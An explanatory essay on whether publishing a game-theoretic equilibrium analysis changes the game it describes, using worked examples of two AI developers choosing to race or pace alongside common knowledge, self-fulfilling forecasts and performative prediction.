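# Does publishing an equilibrium analysis change the game it describes?

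## Games, equilibria and what it means to publish an analysis

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what one party gets depends on what the others do. In an equilibrium analysis of a particular situation, the analyst lists the parties and their options, then derives the combinations of choices that would be stable, meaning that no party would gain by being the only one to change. Unlike a planet whose orbit an astronomer predicts, the parties can often read the analysis and may act on it. A company might respond to an analysis of its own rivalry, and so might its rival and the government that regulates them both.

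Suppose two AI developers, A and B, must each choose whether to race, which means developing AI as fast as possible, or to pace, which means holding development to a speed that safety work can match. An economist publishes a paper on their rivalry, and people at both companies will read it. A real example is *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that can adjust their speed of development at every moment. Of the two patterns, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, only pacing when it is high, and both when it is in between. A much simpler model is enough to show what a reader could take from such an analysis.

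A game, in the technical sense, is a model that lists the players, their possible actions, what they know, and the payoff each gets from every combination of actions. Here the players are developers A and B, the actions are racing and pacing, and each developer chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are numbers that express how much a player values each outcome, and they need not be money. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, in *Philosophy of Game Theory*, explain that payoffs must include everything that could affect a player's choice except beliefs. A's payoffs therefore already include any concern A's directors have for public safety, but not what A expects B to do.

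### A prisoner's dilemma

In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Solving the game means finding each player's best responses. A best response is an action that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what that player believes the others will do. If A expects B to pace, A gets 4 by pacing and 5 by racing, so A should race. If A expects B to race, A gets 0 by pacing and 2 by racing, so A should still race. The table is symmetric, so the same reasoning applies to B.

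Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the other player does. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defines an equilibrium more generally as a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is optimal against those of the others, so that no player gains by changing only their own. Osborne (1997), in *Strategic games*, solves a prisoner's dilemma by finding a pair of actions that are best responses to each other. In the table above, the only such pair is mutual racing, which makes it the only Nash equilibrium. If both developers pace, either gains 1 by switching to racing. If one paces and the other races, the one that paces gains 2 by switching. If both race, a developer that switches alone falls from 2 to 0. In equilibrium each developer gets 2, although each would get 4 if both paced.

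That last feature makes the game a dilemma, and it does not follow from dominance. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race in which the unsafe action dominates the safe one in every round, yet two unsafe players earn 2 each per round while two safe players earn only 1. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and a single round of it is not a dilemma. The dilemma comes from a risk that builds up over the whole race. Two players who always choose safety expect 59 each. Two who never do expect 68 each, multiplied by the probability of escaping the accumulated risk, so they are worse off once that risk exceeds about 13 per cent. A reader who learns only that the unsafe action is dominant therefore cannot tell whether both players would be better off choosing safety.

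### A stag hunt

Another version of the game changes only the payoff for racing against a rival that paces, from 5 to 3, perhaps because the lone racer's lead is worth less than the danger it creates.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* retells the story that gave this game its name, in which two hunters can catch a deer only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If A expects B to pace, A should pace, which gets it 4 rather than the 3 it would get by racing. If A expects B to race, A should race, which gets it 2 rather than 0, so neither action is dominant. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, because a developer that switches alone drops from 4 to 3 in the first case and from 2 to 0 in the second. It is not an equilibrium for one developer to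 pace while the other races, because either would gain by switching.

The stag hunt also has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, as if the player chose at random. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. Suppose B paces with probability 2/3. A's expected payoff is then 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 0 = 8/3 from pacing and 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2 = 8/3 from racing, so A does equally well either way. If A also paces with probability 2/3, the same is true for B, and neither can gain by changing strategy. Pacing is the better choice for a developer only if it thinks the probability that its rival will pace is above 2/3. A company probably wouldn't choose its research plans at random, but Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen describe another interpretation, in which each probability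 is the share of a large population that always takes that action.

When a game has several equilibria, the theory no longer yields a single prediction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that assuming players will reach a particular equilibrium means assuming some process that leads them all to expect the same one. Economists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. Both developers prefer mutual pacing, but a developer that paces for that reason gets 0 if the other does not. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on conflict and coordination, suggested that players may settle on an equilibrium by using details the table leaves out, such as the names of the actions or a shared past. Nash had already remarked, beside an example with two equilibria in unmixed strategies, that empirical tests showed a tendency towards one of them, though nothing in his definition of equilibrium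 favours it. If both players have read a paper that singles out one equilibrium, that paper could also lead them to expect the same one.

Researchers disagree about which of the two tables fits AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in order to reject it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites work by Katzke and Futerman, and by Young, in which the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In the tables here, the disagreement is over whether overtaking a rival that holds back is worth more or less than joint restraint.

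### Private advice and common knowledge

Nash assumed that players act without communicating. Suppose that in the stag hunt both developers are racing, and the economist notices that mutual pacing is also an equilibrium and is better for both. If she told A privately, A would learn about the better equilibrium but would have no new reason to expect B to pace, since B might not have heard about it. If she then told B privately too, both would know about it, but neither would know that the other did, so A would still have to worry about pacing alone and getting 0.

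Publication can also create common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Mutual knowledge requires only that everyone knows the fact. Making a fact common knowledge can change what people do even if they all knew it already, as a puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) shows. In the two-person case, both diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see only the other's face. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, which both already know, and says he will keep ringing a bell until anyone who is messy has wiped her face. Neither diner moves at the first ring, but both wipe their faces at the second. Each has worked out that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce and wiped her face at the first ring.

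Before the cook spoke, both could see that someone was messy. If the cook had whispered it to each of them separately, they could have sat there all evening. Aaronson explains why in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, using a version of the puzzle with muddy children. Each knew that someone was messy but could not be sure the other knew it, because her own face might have been clean. The open announcement removed that doubt.

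A paper may not create common knowledge the way an announcement at a dinner table does. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out formally, common knowledge rests on a public event. Everyone must know of the event and be able to infer from it both that everyone else knows of it and that the fact in question is true. They must also know that the others reason as they do. An academic paper may fail to meet any of these conditions. A's managers may not have read it. If they have, they may not know whether B's managers have too, or may doubt that B's managers drew the same conclusion from the mathematics. Even if it were common knowledge that mutual pacing is an equilibrium, it would not follow that the developers have common knowledge that they will pace, because the same paper shows that mutual racing is also an equilibrium.

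People seem to grasp the difference between public and private information without training in logic. In the experiments reported in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), more participants took the risk of trying to coordinate when a loudspeaker had broadcast the payoffs than when a messenger had told both partners or each had learned them separately. In the set-up, as described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, a baker had to decide whether to make hot dog buns without being certain that the butcher would make the hot dogs. About 10 per cent of participants with only private knowledge took the risk, compared with just under half of those who also knew something about what the butcher had heard.

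De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, asked people what two characters in a story knew about each other's knowledge of an event. When the characters had witnessed the event together, participants were on average 87.7 per cent confident that the characters knew of it, and still 72.5 per cent confident of beliefs nested six levels deep. When one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge, participants wrongly judged beliefs of unlimited depth to be justified 23.3 per cent of the time. Someone who has read a paper might make the same mistake and assume that everyone who matters has read it too.

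One experiment gives reason to be cautious about how much the public setting adds. In *You Better Play 7*, Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012) had 90 students in Rome play a relative of the stag hunt in randomly matched pairs. Each player picked a number from 1 to 7. Both earned the maximum if they both chose 7, but a player who chose 7 earned little if the other chose a low number. After three rounds, some students received a suggestion to pick 7, delivered in different ways. The table shows how often both members of a pair then chose 7.

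| How players received the suggestion | Pairs in which both chose 7 |
|---|---|
| No suggestion | 13.8% |
| On each player's own screen | 27.3% |
| On screen, then exchanged as a message with a confirmation of reading | 52% |
| Read aloud to the whole room | 28.8% |

Reading the advice aloud did no better than showing it privately. The comparison is imperfect because the experimenter read the advice aloud only once, while the screens repeated it every round. But the private messages were already doing better in the first round after the advice, before any repetition. Players' written forecasts suggest that those with private screens assumed the others had seen the same text. Advice can evidently work without common knowledge if its readers guess that everyone has received it.

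### Prediction, play and the game

Publishing an analysis could affect whether its prediction remains correct, how people play, or the game itself, meaning its players, actions, payoffs, information or rules. It may affect some of these and not others, and someone who claims that publication undermined an analysis, or made it come true, could be referring to any of the three.

In the stag hunt, suppose that A was about to pace and B to race when the economist publishes a prediction that both will race. (Philosophers dispute whether an equilibrium should serve as a prediction or as advice.) A's managers read it, conclude that B will race, and decide to race too. The prediction is correct, but publishing it changed how A played without changing the payoff table. Now suppose that both developers were racing from the start, and that the economist adds to her prediction a remark that mutual pacing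 would leave them both better off. If each takes the remark as a sign of what the other will do, both switch to pacing, which makes the prediction false. Her mathematics is still sound, because whether mutual racing is an equilibrium depends on the payoff table and not on what A and B go on to do.

Publication can also change the payoffs. Suppose the developers are in the prisoner's dilemma, and a regulator who has read the analysis imposes a penalty, worth 2, on any developer that races while its rival paces. The payoff for doing so falls from 5 to 3, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into the stag hunt, and mutual pacing becomes an equilibrium. Yet if neither developer trusts the other, both may go on racing, in which case the economist's forecast of a race is still correct even though the game has changed.

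The line between a change of play and a change of game is least obvious when publication conveys information. If A's managers only revise their opinion of what B will do, the game is the same, since beliefs about a rival's choice are not part of it. But if the paper contains an estimate of accident risk that neither developer had, it changes what they know about their own payoffs, which is part of the game. A real paper may do both. An observer who sees the two developers racing after publication can say that the prediction was correct. To tell whether publication changed their play or their game, the observer would also have to know what the developers would have done, and which game they would have been playing, if the economist had not published the paper.

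## Equilibrium as prediction, as advice and as a guide to policy

In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, mutual racing is the only equilibrium. An industry analyst may read this result descriptively, as a claim about what players do or will do, and forecast that both developers will race. A's directors and a legislator may read it prescriptively, as guidance on what to do. The directors may take it as advice to race, and the legislator may take it as a reason to change the rules, since both developers would be better off if both paced.

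Suppose both developers pace after the analysis is published. The forecast was wrong, but the advice to race may still have been sound, since A would have got 5 instead of 4 by racing. If the developers paced because of a law the legislator passed after reading the analysis, she has no reason to complain about it. A forecast fails when people regularly do something else. Advice fails when another action had a higher expected payoff, given what the player knew. A case for changing the rules fails when the new rule does not bring the better outcome, or when the old rule did not cause the bad one.

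### Prediction: populations that learn by experience

In his 1950 doctoral thesis, Nash gave two reasons to expect an equilibrium. The first applies to rational players who know the whole game and play it once. A prediction they all know can hold only if none of them wants to depart from it. The second, his "mass-action" interpretation, requires no theory of the players. Giocoli's *Nash Equilibrium* (2004) reports that Nash left both out of his 1951 article, and for decades few economists knew of the mass-action version.

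At the seminar transcribed in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the economist Jörgen Weibull explained how people can come to play a Nash equilibrium without knowing the payoff table or reasoning about one another. In his account, each role in the game has a large population of people, and chance repeatedly draws one person from each population to play. The players gather experience of how well each action pays. If the share of people taking each action stays steady, they can learn the average payoffs, and they will then use only the actions that pay best. Every action in use is therefore a best response to what the other populations do, so the populations are in a Nash equilibrium.

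Suppose that many small developers meet in random pairs and play the stag hunt of the previous section. If 60 per cent of them pace, pacing earns 2.4 on average and racing earns 2.6. Developers learn from experience that racing earns more, so pacing declines until everyone races. If 70 per cent pace, pacing earns 2.8 and racing earns 2.7, so pacing spreads until everyone paces. The tipping point is two thirds, the same as the probability of pacing in the mixed equilibrium. Developers can reach either outcome without knowing that an equilibrium exists.

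Once such a population has settled, publishing the equilibrium gives no individual a reason to change, because each participant already takes the action that experience has shown to be best. Publication could make more difference earlier, if many people respond at once. If 60 per cent of developers pace, a paper that persuaded another 10 per cent to try pacing would raise the share above two thirds, and the remaining developers would then learn from experience to pace too.

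Publishing an analysis could also matter where people learn by copying. Weibull shows that if people switch only between actions already in use, a population can stay indefinitely at a point that is not an equilibrium, because nobody tries the action with the higher payoff. Suppose that everyone in the prisoner's dilemma paces, each getting 4, and nobody has ever raced. An economist then publishes a paper showing that a lone racer would get 5. A few developers try it, others copy them, and eventually everyone races and gets 2 instead of 4. The theory now describes the population correctly, but only because someone published it.

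This complication does not arise in biology, because animals and plants do not read the analysis. In a talk he wrote with Peter Hammerstein for the same seminar, Reinhard Selten reported that in a standard genetic model, natural selection and mutation must lead to a Nash equilibrium if they converge at all.

Firms and governments can read a published analysis of the game they are in, and reading it could change that game. In a thesis passage that Giocoli quotes, Nash remarked that groups in economics or international politics may be in a non-cooperative game without realising it, "the non-awareness helping to make the situation truly non-cooperative". A non-cooperative game is one in which the players cannot make enforceable agreements. Parties who learn from a paper that they are in such a game have a reason to talk to each other and look for a way to make an agreement binding. Publication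 could therefore remove a condition that the analyst relied on. The mass-action argument also needs many plays against changing opponents. Two or three large companies that compete once to build a new technology have no such experience to learn from, so a forecast about them has to be based on how they reason.

Any forecast also depends on the analyst's choice of game. Menezes and Quiggin (2007), in *Can game theory be saved?*, argue that a theorist can present almost any outcome as the equilibrium of some game, provided that no party would have done better by staying out. In one of their examples, two election candidates spend money to win a prize worth 1. If each candidate chooses how much to spend, each spends 1/4. If each chooses how much influence over voters to buy, at a price that rises with the total bought, each spends 1/6. If they bid against each other on the price they offer voters,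 each spends 1/2, so together they spend the full value of the prize. An analyst who picks among these models after seeing what the candidates spent cannot be wrong, so a match between model and result is no evidence for the theory. Menezes and Quiggin suggest narrowing the choice by using knowledge of the institutions and observing how the parties deal with each other. Publishing the model beforehand would at least commit the analyst to one of them.

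### Advice: when the other side may not play its part

Eric van Damme notes in Kuhn and colleagues that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose book founded game theory, held that a player should still be willing to follow the theory when others do not. Nash equilibrium does not guarantee this when a player's best action depends on the other's. The problem does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because racing is best whatever the other player does.

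Suppose A and B must each launch a product in spring or autumn. A's product looks good beside B's, so A wants to launch in the same season as B. B wants to avoid the comparison.

| | B launches in spring | B launches in autumn |
|---|---|---|
| **A launches in spring** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **A launches in autumn** | 1, 3 | 3, 0 |

Whatever pair of seasons they choose, one of them would want to switch. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies: A launches in spring with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/2. Each then expects the same payoff from either season, 2 for A and 3/4 for B.

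An adviser who looked only at the equilibrium would tell A to choose spring with probability 3/4. The next table gives A's expected payoff from that strategy and from two others, depending on what B does.

| A's strategy | B chooses spring half the time | B chooses autumn 80% of the time | B always chooses spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring with probability 3/4 (equilibrium) | 2 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Spring with probability 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
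| Always autumn | 2 | 2.6 | 1 |

If A chooses spring with probability 1/3, its expected payoff is 2 whatever B does. A's equilibrium strategy yields no more than that when B also plays its equilibrium strategy. It yields less if B leans towards autumn and more if B leans towards spring, but the theory gives A no reason to count on B leaning towards spring. However, the safe strategy of choosing spring with probability 1/3 would be a bad forecast of what A will do. If B expected A to use it, B would launch in spring, and A would then do better to launch in spring too.

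Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey began an exchange on this problem in *Management Science* with *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). The paper takes the Bayesian view that a player can express uncertainty about anything, including a rival's choice, as a personal probability. The player then picks the action with the highest expected payoff. If A has seen B launch in autumn in eight years out of ten and expects the habit to continue, A should launch in autumn, for an expected payoff of 2.6. The calculation doesn't use the equilibrium. On this approach, it matters little whether a game has two players or many, but it matters more whether they play once or repeatedly, presumably because past play is evidence about the next choice.

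John Harsanyi, who later shared a Nobel prize with Nash, replied in the same issue with *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. He objected that Kadane and Larkey were ignoring the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. The launch game shows how this could matter. If B realises that A has learned its habit and plans an autumn launch, B will move to spring, and A will get 1 instead of the 2.6 it expected. Harsanyi added that even players who doubt each other's complete rationality can use the theory as a rough guide to what the others will do.

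Harsanyi was surely right that A knows more about its rival than the rival's record. But mutual rationality does not by itself lead to the equilibrium, a point that *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* credits to Kadane and Larkey. A might launch in spring because it expects B to do so. B would have reason to choose spring if it expected A to choose autumn, A would choose autumn if it expected B to, and B would choose autumn if it expected A to choose spring. All these beliefs are consistent with both companies being rational, so both could launch in spring, although B would regret it. An adviser who recommends the equilibrium therefore needs some reason to think that the players' beliefs about each other are correct.

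Kadane and Larkey broadened their complaint in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983). They argued that decision researchers often confuse normative statements, about what people should do, with positive ones, about what people do, and that poor testing of models allows the confusion to persist. "A launches in spring with probability 3/4" could be either kind of statement. If A launches every autumn, the analyst can say that A ought to have mixed, and if A asks why it should mix, she can answer that this is how rational companies behave. Unless she says beforehand which she means, neither A's conduct nor its profits can be evidence against her claim.

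Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, tried to reconcile the two camps. He conceded that the usual case for equilibrium looks like a "plain old circular argument", because each player should play its part only if it believes the other will. He then assumed common knowledge that every player maximises expected payoff, and that players' beliefs differ only because their information does. From these assumptions he proved that their choices form a correlated equilibrium, a broader notion than Nash's. Players in a correlated equilibrium act as if a mediator had privately suggested an action to each of them, and none could gain by ignoring the suggestion while the others followed theirs.

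One of Aumann's examples is the game of chicken. Applied to the two developers, it gives each 6 if both pace and 0 if both race, while a lone racer gets 7 and its rival 2. A mediator picks at random, with equal probability, between mutual pacing, A racing alone and B racing alone, and tells each developer only its own part. A developer told to race knows that its rival will pace, so it gets 7 by racing and would get only 6 by pacing. A developer told to pace knows that its rival is equally likely to pace or race, so it expects 4 from pacing and 3.5 from racing. Each developer expects 5 overall, compared with about 4.67 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. The advice works only if it stays private. If the mediator announced that she had picked mutual pacing, either developer could raise its payoff from 6 to 7 by racing.

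Aumann wrote as an outside observer who does not know what the players will choose, so his theorem concerns the pattern such an observer should expect. He later addressed the player's problem with Jacques Drèze. They argued that players cannot learn from equilibrium theories how they should play or what they should expect, and that even when a game has only one equilibrium, it is not clear that the players should play it or expect its payoff. The launch game fits their argument, since A can secure its equilibrium payoff without playing its equilibrium strategy. Aumann and Drèze proposed to set equilibrium aside and ask directly how rational players should play.

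### Models of how players see their situation

In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) saw game theory as an inquiry into the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, and did not regard prediction as its aim. On this view, a good model includes the factors that the decision-makers consider relevant, which may differ from the physical rules of the situation. Suppose that a third developer could overtake both A and B, but neither of them considers it. An analyst forecasting who will finish first has to include the third developer, but one describing how A and B reason can leave it out. The omission would be a mistake only if A and B did worry about the third developer.

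If Rubinstein is right, publication can make a model obsolete by changing only how the players see their situation. For example, A's managers might read an analysis with three players and start watching a company they had ignored. The two-player model, which had described their view of the situation well, would then no longer describe it.

### Policy: publishing an equilibrium so that someone will remove it

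Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, invented the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 for a seminar he gave to psychologists at Stanford. According to Kuhn and colleagues, he meant it to illustrate Nash equilibrium and the paradox that an equilibrium can be socially undesirable. Much policy analysis has the same form. The analyst assumes that everyone responds sensibly to incentives, derives an outcome that nobody wants, and concludes that the rules are at fault.

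The assumption that people behave sensibly is useful here even if it is not quite true. Giocoli explains that if people always do the best they can for themselves, an analyst can attribute a change in their behaviour to a change in institutions, without considering shifts in their tastes or psychology. In the prisoner's dilemma, the analyst does not have to show that A's directors are reckless, because careful directors with the same payoffs would race too. Replacing the board would therefore not help, but changing the payoffs might.

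A policymaker also needs an analysis of the game that a new rule would create. The penalty in the previous section, which fell only on a developer that raced alone, left mutual racing as an equilibrium. Suppose instead that the regulator imposes a fine of 3 on any developer that races, whatever its rival does. A developer now gets 2 from racing and 4 from pacing if its rival paces, and −1 from racing and 0 from pacing if its rival races, so pacing is the dominant strategy. This forecast can still fail, for instance if the regulator cannot detect racing or if the developers value a lead more than the analyst supposed. It also depends on the choice of model. In Menezes and Quiggin's election, a legislator deciding whether to cap campaign spending would expect the candidates to waste a third of the prize under one model and all of it under another.

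The analyst predicted that the developers would race if the rules stayed as they were. If the fine works and nobody races, as she wanted, that does not refute her prediction, because the rules changed. School authorities, among others, have changed their rules after economists published similar analyses, and it would be odd to fault the economists because the old problems then disappeared.

A false forecast does not prove that the policy worked either. The developers might have paced without the fine because their payoffs never formed a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, the rule only added enforcement costs. Evidence of how they behaved before the fine, or how similar companies behave in a country without one, could help show whether the fine made a difference. Without such evidence, the analyst could claim credit whatever happens, either for predicting the race or for preventing it.

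The legislator is also unlikely to be the paper's only reader. The developers can read it before any rule changes, and if they are really in a stag hunt, a forecast meant to alarm a regulator may lead them to start the race.

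## Why an equilibrium prediction can survive being known

A forecast can also defeat itself by giving someone who learns of it a reason to prove it wrong. Oskar Morgenstern described such a case in 1935, and *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (Glasner 2017) reproduces the passage. Sherlock Holmes is fleeing by train from London to Dover, and Professor Moriarty is after him. Holmes expects Moriarty to overtake him in a faster special train, so he gets off at a station on the way, and Moriarty goes on to Dover. A cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and gone to the earlier station, but Holmes could have foreseen that and stayed on to Dover, and so on without end. If a forecaster names either station for Holmes and Moriarty believes the forecast, Moriarty will go there, and Holmes, knowing this, will choose the other.

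Morgenstern thought that only an arbitrary decision could end this chain, no matter how much anyone knew. He concluded that unlimited foresight and economic equilibrium are incompatible. He was criticizing economists who assumed that everyone in a market foresees future prices.

Glasner credits the reply to Friedrich Hayek, who explained in 1937 that correct foresight is part of what economists mean by an equilibrium over time, not a precondition for reaching one. An equilibrium exists when everyone's plans rest on correct expectations and therefore fit together. On this view, Holmes and Moriarty cannot both foresee correctly because their game has no equilibrium if each can only pick one station or the other. Morgenstern had found a game in which no prediction of one definite choice for each player survives being known, but in other games such a prediction can survive.

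### Nash's test for a rational prediction

In the prisoner's dilemma, if A's managers read that B will race, A still does best by racing. Nash required any rational prediction of rational players to have this property. In a passage of his 1950 thesis that van Damme quotes in Kuhn and colleagues, he wanted the prediction to be unique and the players to be able to deduce and use it. He added that a player's knowledge of what to expect from the others "should not lead him to act out of conformity with the prediction". Only a Nash equilibrium meets this last condition, and van Damme comments that any other theory of rational play would destroy itself.

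A market with two sellers shows how the test works. In 1838 the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed two owners of mineral springs who each decide how much water to sell. Suppose the price is 12 minus the total they sell, and production costs nothing. Both owners would earn more by selling 3 units each than by selling any other equal amount. But an owner who expects the other to sell 3 earns most by selling 4.5, so a forecast of 3 each fails once they believe it. An owner who expects the other to sell 4 earns most by selling 4, so neither has a reason to depart from a forecast of 4 each.

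Cournot explained that the owners would get there by adjusting in turn. If one starts at 6, the other sells 3, the first then cuts back to 4.5, the other moves to 3.75, and they close in on 4. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, reports that economists argued over this account for decades, because each owner keeps expecting the other to keep selling the same amount and ignores the evidence that he does not. Nash's argument avoids the problem. Owners who know the demand curve and the costs can calculate the 4 and expect it from the start. Streb points out that in a paper on bargaining, also from 1950, Nash already wrote that a game's unique solution gives the players their "rational expectations".

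According to Van Damme, the argument assumes that the players are willing to randomise if the solution requires it, that they know both the game and its solution, and that the solution is unique. In a game with several equilibria, such as the stag hunt, each equilibrium would survive being known. Nash showed that if rational players can work out a single prediction of their own behaviour, it must be an equilibrium, but he did not show that they can always work one out.

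### Public forecasts that come true

Outside small games, a forecaster usually predicts a quantity, such as a price or a share of the vote, and people respond to the forecast in ways that may have little to do with game theory. The sociologist Robert Merton drew attention to self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948, and some social scientists came to doubt that a public prediction of a social event could be correct. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used a theorem from topology to show that correct public predictions are often possible in principle.

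*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes Grunberg and Modigliani's model of a typical commodity market, in which suppliers' price expectations depend on a published forecast P. The resulting price is p = R(P), where R describes how the market responds to the forecast. A public forecast P* is correct if R(P*) = P*, which makes P* a fixed point of R. Brouwer had proved that a fixed point exists if R is continuous and its values stay within the range of possible forecasts.

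Suppose a newspaper forecasts what share p of a town's drivers will use a certain road tomorrow. The higher the forecast, the more drivers stay away to avoid a jam, and the share that uses the road is 0.9 − 0.6p. If the newspaper publishes 0.9, only 0.9 − 0.54 = 0.36 of the drivers use it. The forecast comes true only if p = 0.9 − 0.6p, so the newspaper has to publish 0.5625.

Some forecast must work in this example. If the newspaper forecasts 0, the actual share is 0.9, above the forecast. If it forecasts 1, the actual share is 0.3, below the forecast. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the actual share minus the forecast changes continuously from positive to negative, so at some point it is zero. The same holds for any other continuous response, since the actual share cannot be below 0 or above 1. Simon applied the theorem to election polls. A poll may draw voters towards the leading candidate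 or towards the one behind, but if the vote responds continuously to the published figure, at least one figure would be correct if published.

The drivers' response to the forecast must be continuous. If all the drivers took the road whenever the forecast was below one half and none did otherwise, the actual share would jump from 1 to 0 without ever matching the forecast. Moriarty's response to a forecast about Holmes jumps in the same way. A town's response is smoother because each driver gives up on the road at a different forecast level. With a thousand drivers, the share still moves in steps of a thousandth, so the newspaper's forecast may be off by one driver.

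Finding the right forecast is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera stresses that the forecaster must know all of R, including how much people believe her. If half the drivers ignore the newspaper and assume the road will be empty, the response becomes 0.9 − 0.3p. If the newspaper still forecasts 0.5625, about 0.73 of the drivers will take the road. The correct forecast would have been about 0.69.

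A forecaster can also find the fixed point by trial and error. If the newspaper first forecasts 0.9 and then publishes each day the share it counted the day before, its forecasts run 0.9, 0.36, 0.684, 0.49, 0.606 and gradually approach the fixed point of 0.5625. They converge because a change in the forecast moves traffic by only 0.6 times as much. If traffic moved by more than the forecast did, the forecasts would swing further from the fixed point each day until they reached the limits of the range.

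In Palacio-Vera's own model, members of the public revise their expectations after each error. Some are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam. Others are "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If a significant proportion are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe her. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, it can come true even where no correct private forecast was possible, so the main obstacle is the forecaster's credibility.

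The 1954 result has limits even in theory. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the result to a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even for an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, restated the original claim modestly, saying that in most cases where a public prediction defeats itself, at least one correct prediction conceptually exists.

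A correct public forecast is also a Nash equilibrium if everyone's response to it is a best response. Suppose that the road, when empty, saves drivers anything from −1 to 9 minutes compared with their alternative, spread evenly across the town, and that traffic delays everyone on it by 6p minutes, where p is the share of drivers who use it. A driver gains from using the road if it would save her more than 6p minutes when empty, so the share who gain is 0.9 − 0.6p. At p = 0.5625 the delay is 3.375 minutes, and the drivers on the road are exactly those who would save more than that when it is empty, so no driver would gain by switching alone. If drivers overestimated the delay, a forecast could come true without being an equilibrium, because some of those who stayed away would have been better off on the road.

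Machine-learning researchers have rediscovered the problem, because a predictive model can change the data it was built to predict. A bank that charges more interest to customers whom its model rates as risky may push some of them into default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that arise once it is in use. The paper proves that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, where how weak depends on the shape of the error measure. The newspaper's daily corrections are a simple case of such retraining. A stable model may not have the smallest possible error, since another model might make people easier to predict.

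Later work has moved towards strategy and power. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang and colleagues, 2023) studies competing firms that train models on a population that reacts to all of them. It shows that retraining leads to a stable combination of models under mild conditions, but this can differ from a Nash equilibrium, in which each firm also accounts for its own effect on the data. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning a pattern from steering people towards what the model predicts. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured steering with a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results to see how far a search engine can redirect clicks. The theory is now fairly well developed, but such measurements are still rare.

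### Strategies that a player can announce

Holmes can escape Morgenstern's chain by choosing his station at random. Matching pennies, a simpler game with the same structure, shows why this helps. Players A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails. B pays A a dollar if the pennies match, and A pays B a dollar if they don't. The game is zero-sum, meaning whatever one player wins, the other loses.

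If A announces heads, B shows tails and wins. If A announces that she will show heads with probability 0.6, B again shows tails and wins 20 cents a game on average. But if A announces that she will toss her coin and show whichever side comes up, B's average winnings are zero whatever he does. A has to keep the result of the toss secret, but she loses nothing by publishing the probabilities.

A strategy like this, which makes a player's worst expected result as good as possible, is called a minimax strategy. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, a player who has to announce her probabilities first can guarantee herself as much as if she had heard her opponent's first. In their 1944 book, he and Morgenstern used this to solve the chase. They valued a capture at 100 to Moriarty, Holmes's escape to the Continent at −50, and the outcome where Holmes gets off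 early while Moriarty goes to Dover at 0. Holmes should then get off early with probability 0.6, and Moriarty should go to Dover with probability 0.6, so they meet with probability 0.48. If Moriarty learned Holmes's probabilities, he would expect 40 from either station, so knowing them would not help him.

The guarantee depends on the game being zero-sum. If A announces its equilibrium strategy in the previous section's launch game, B has no reason to prefer either season, but A gets 3.25 if B picks spring and only 0.75 if B picks autumn. In a zero-sum game, a strategy that leaves the opponent indifferent also fixes the player's own payoff. Von Neumann and Morgenstern already had a version of Nash's argument, as van Damme notes in Kuhn and colleagues, but were satisfied with its conclusion only for two-player zero-sum games. They thought players in other games might form coalitions or pay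 one another outside the rules.

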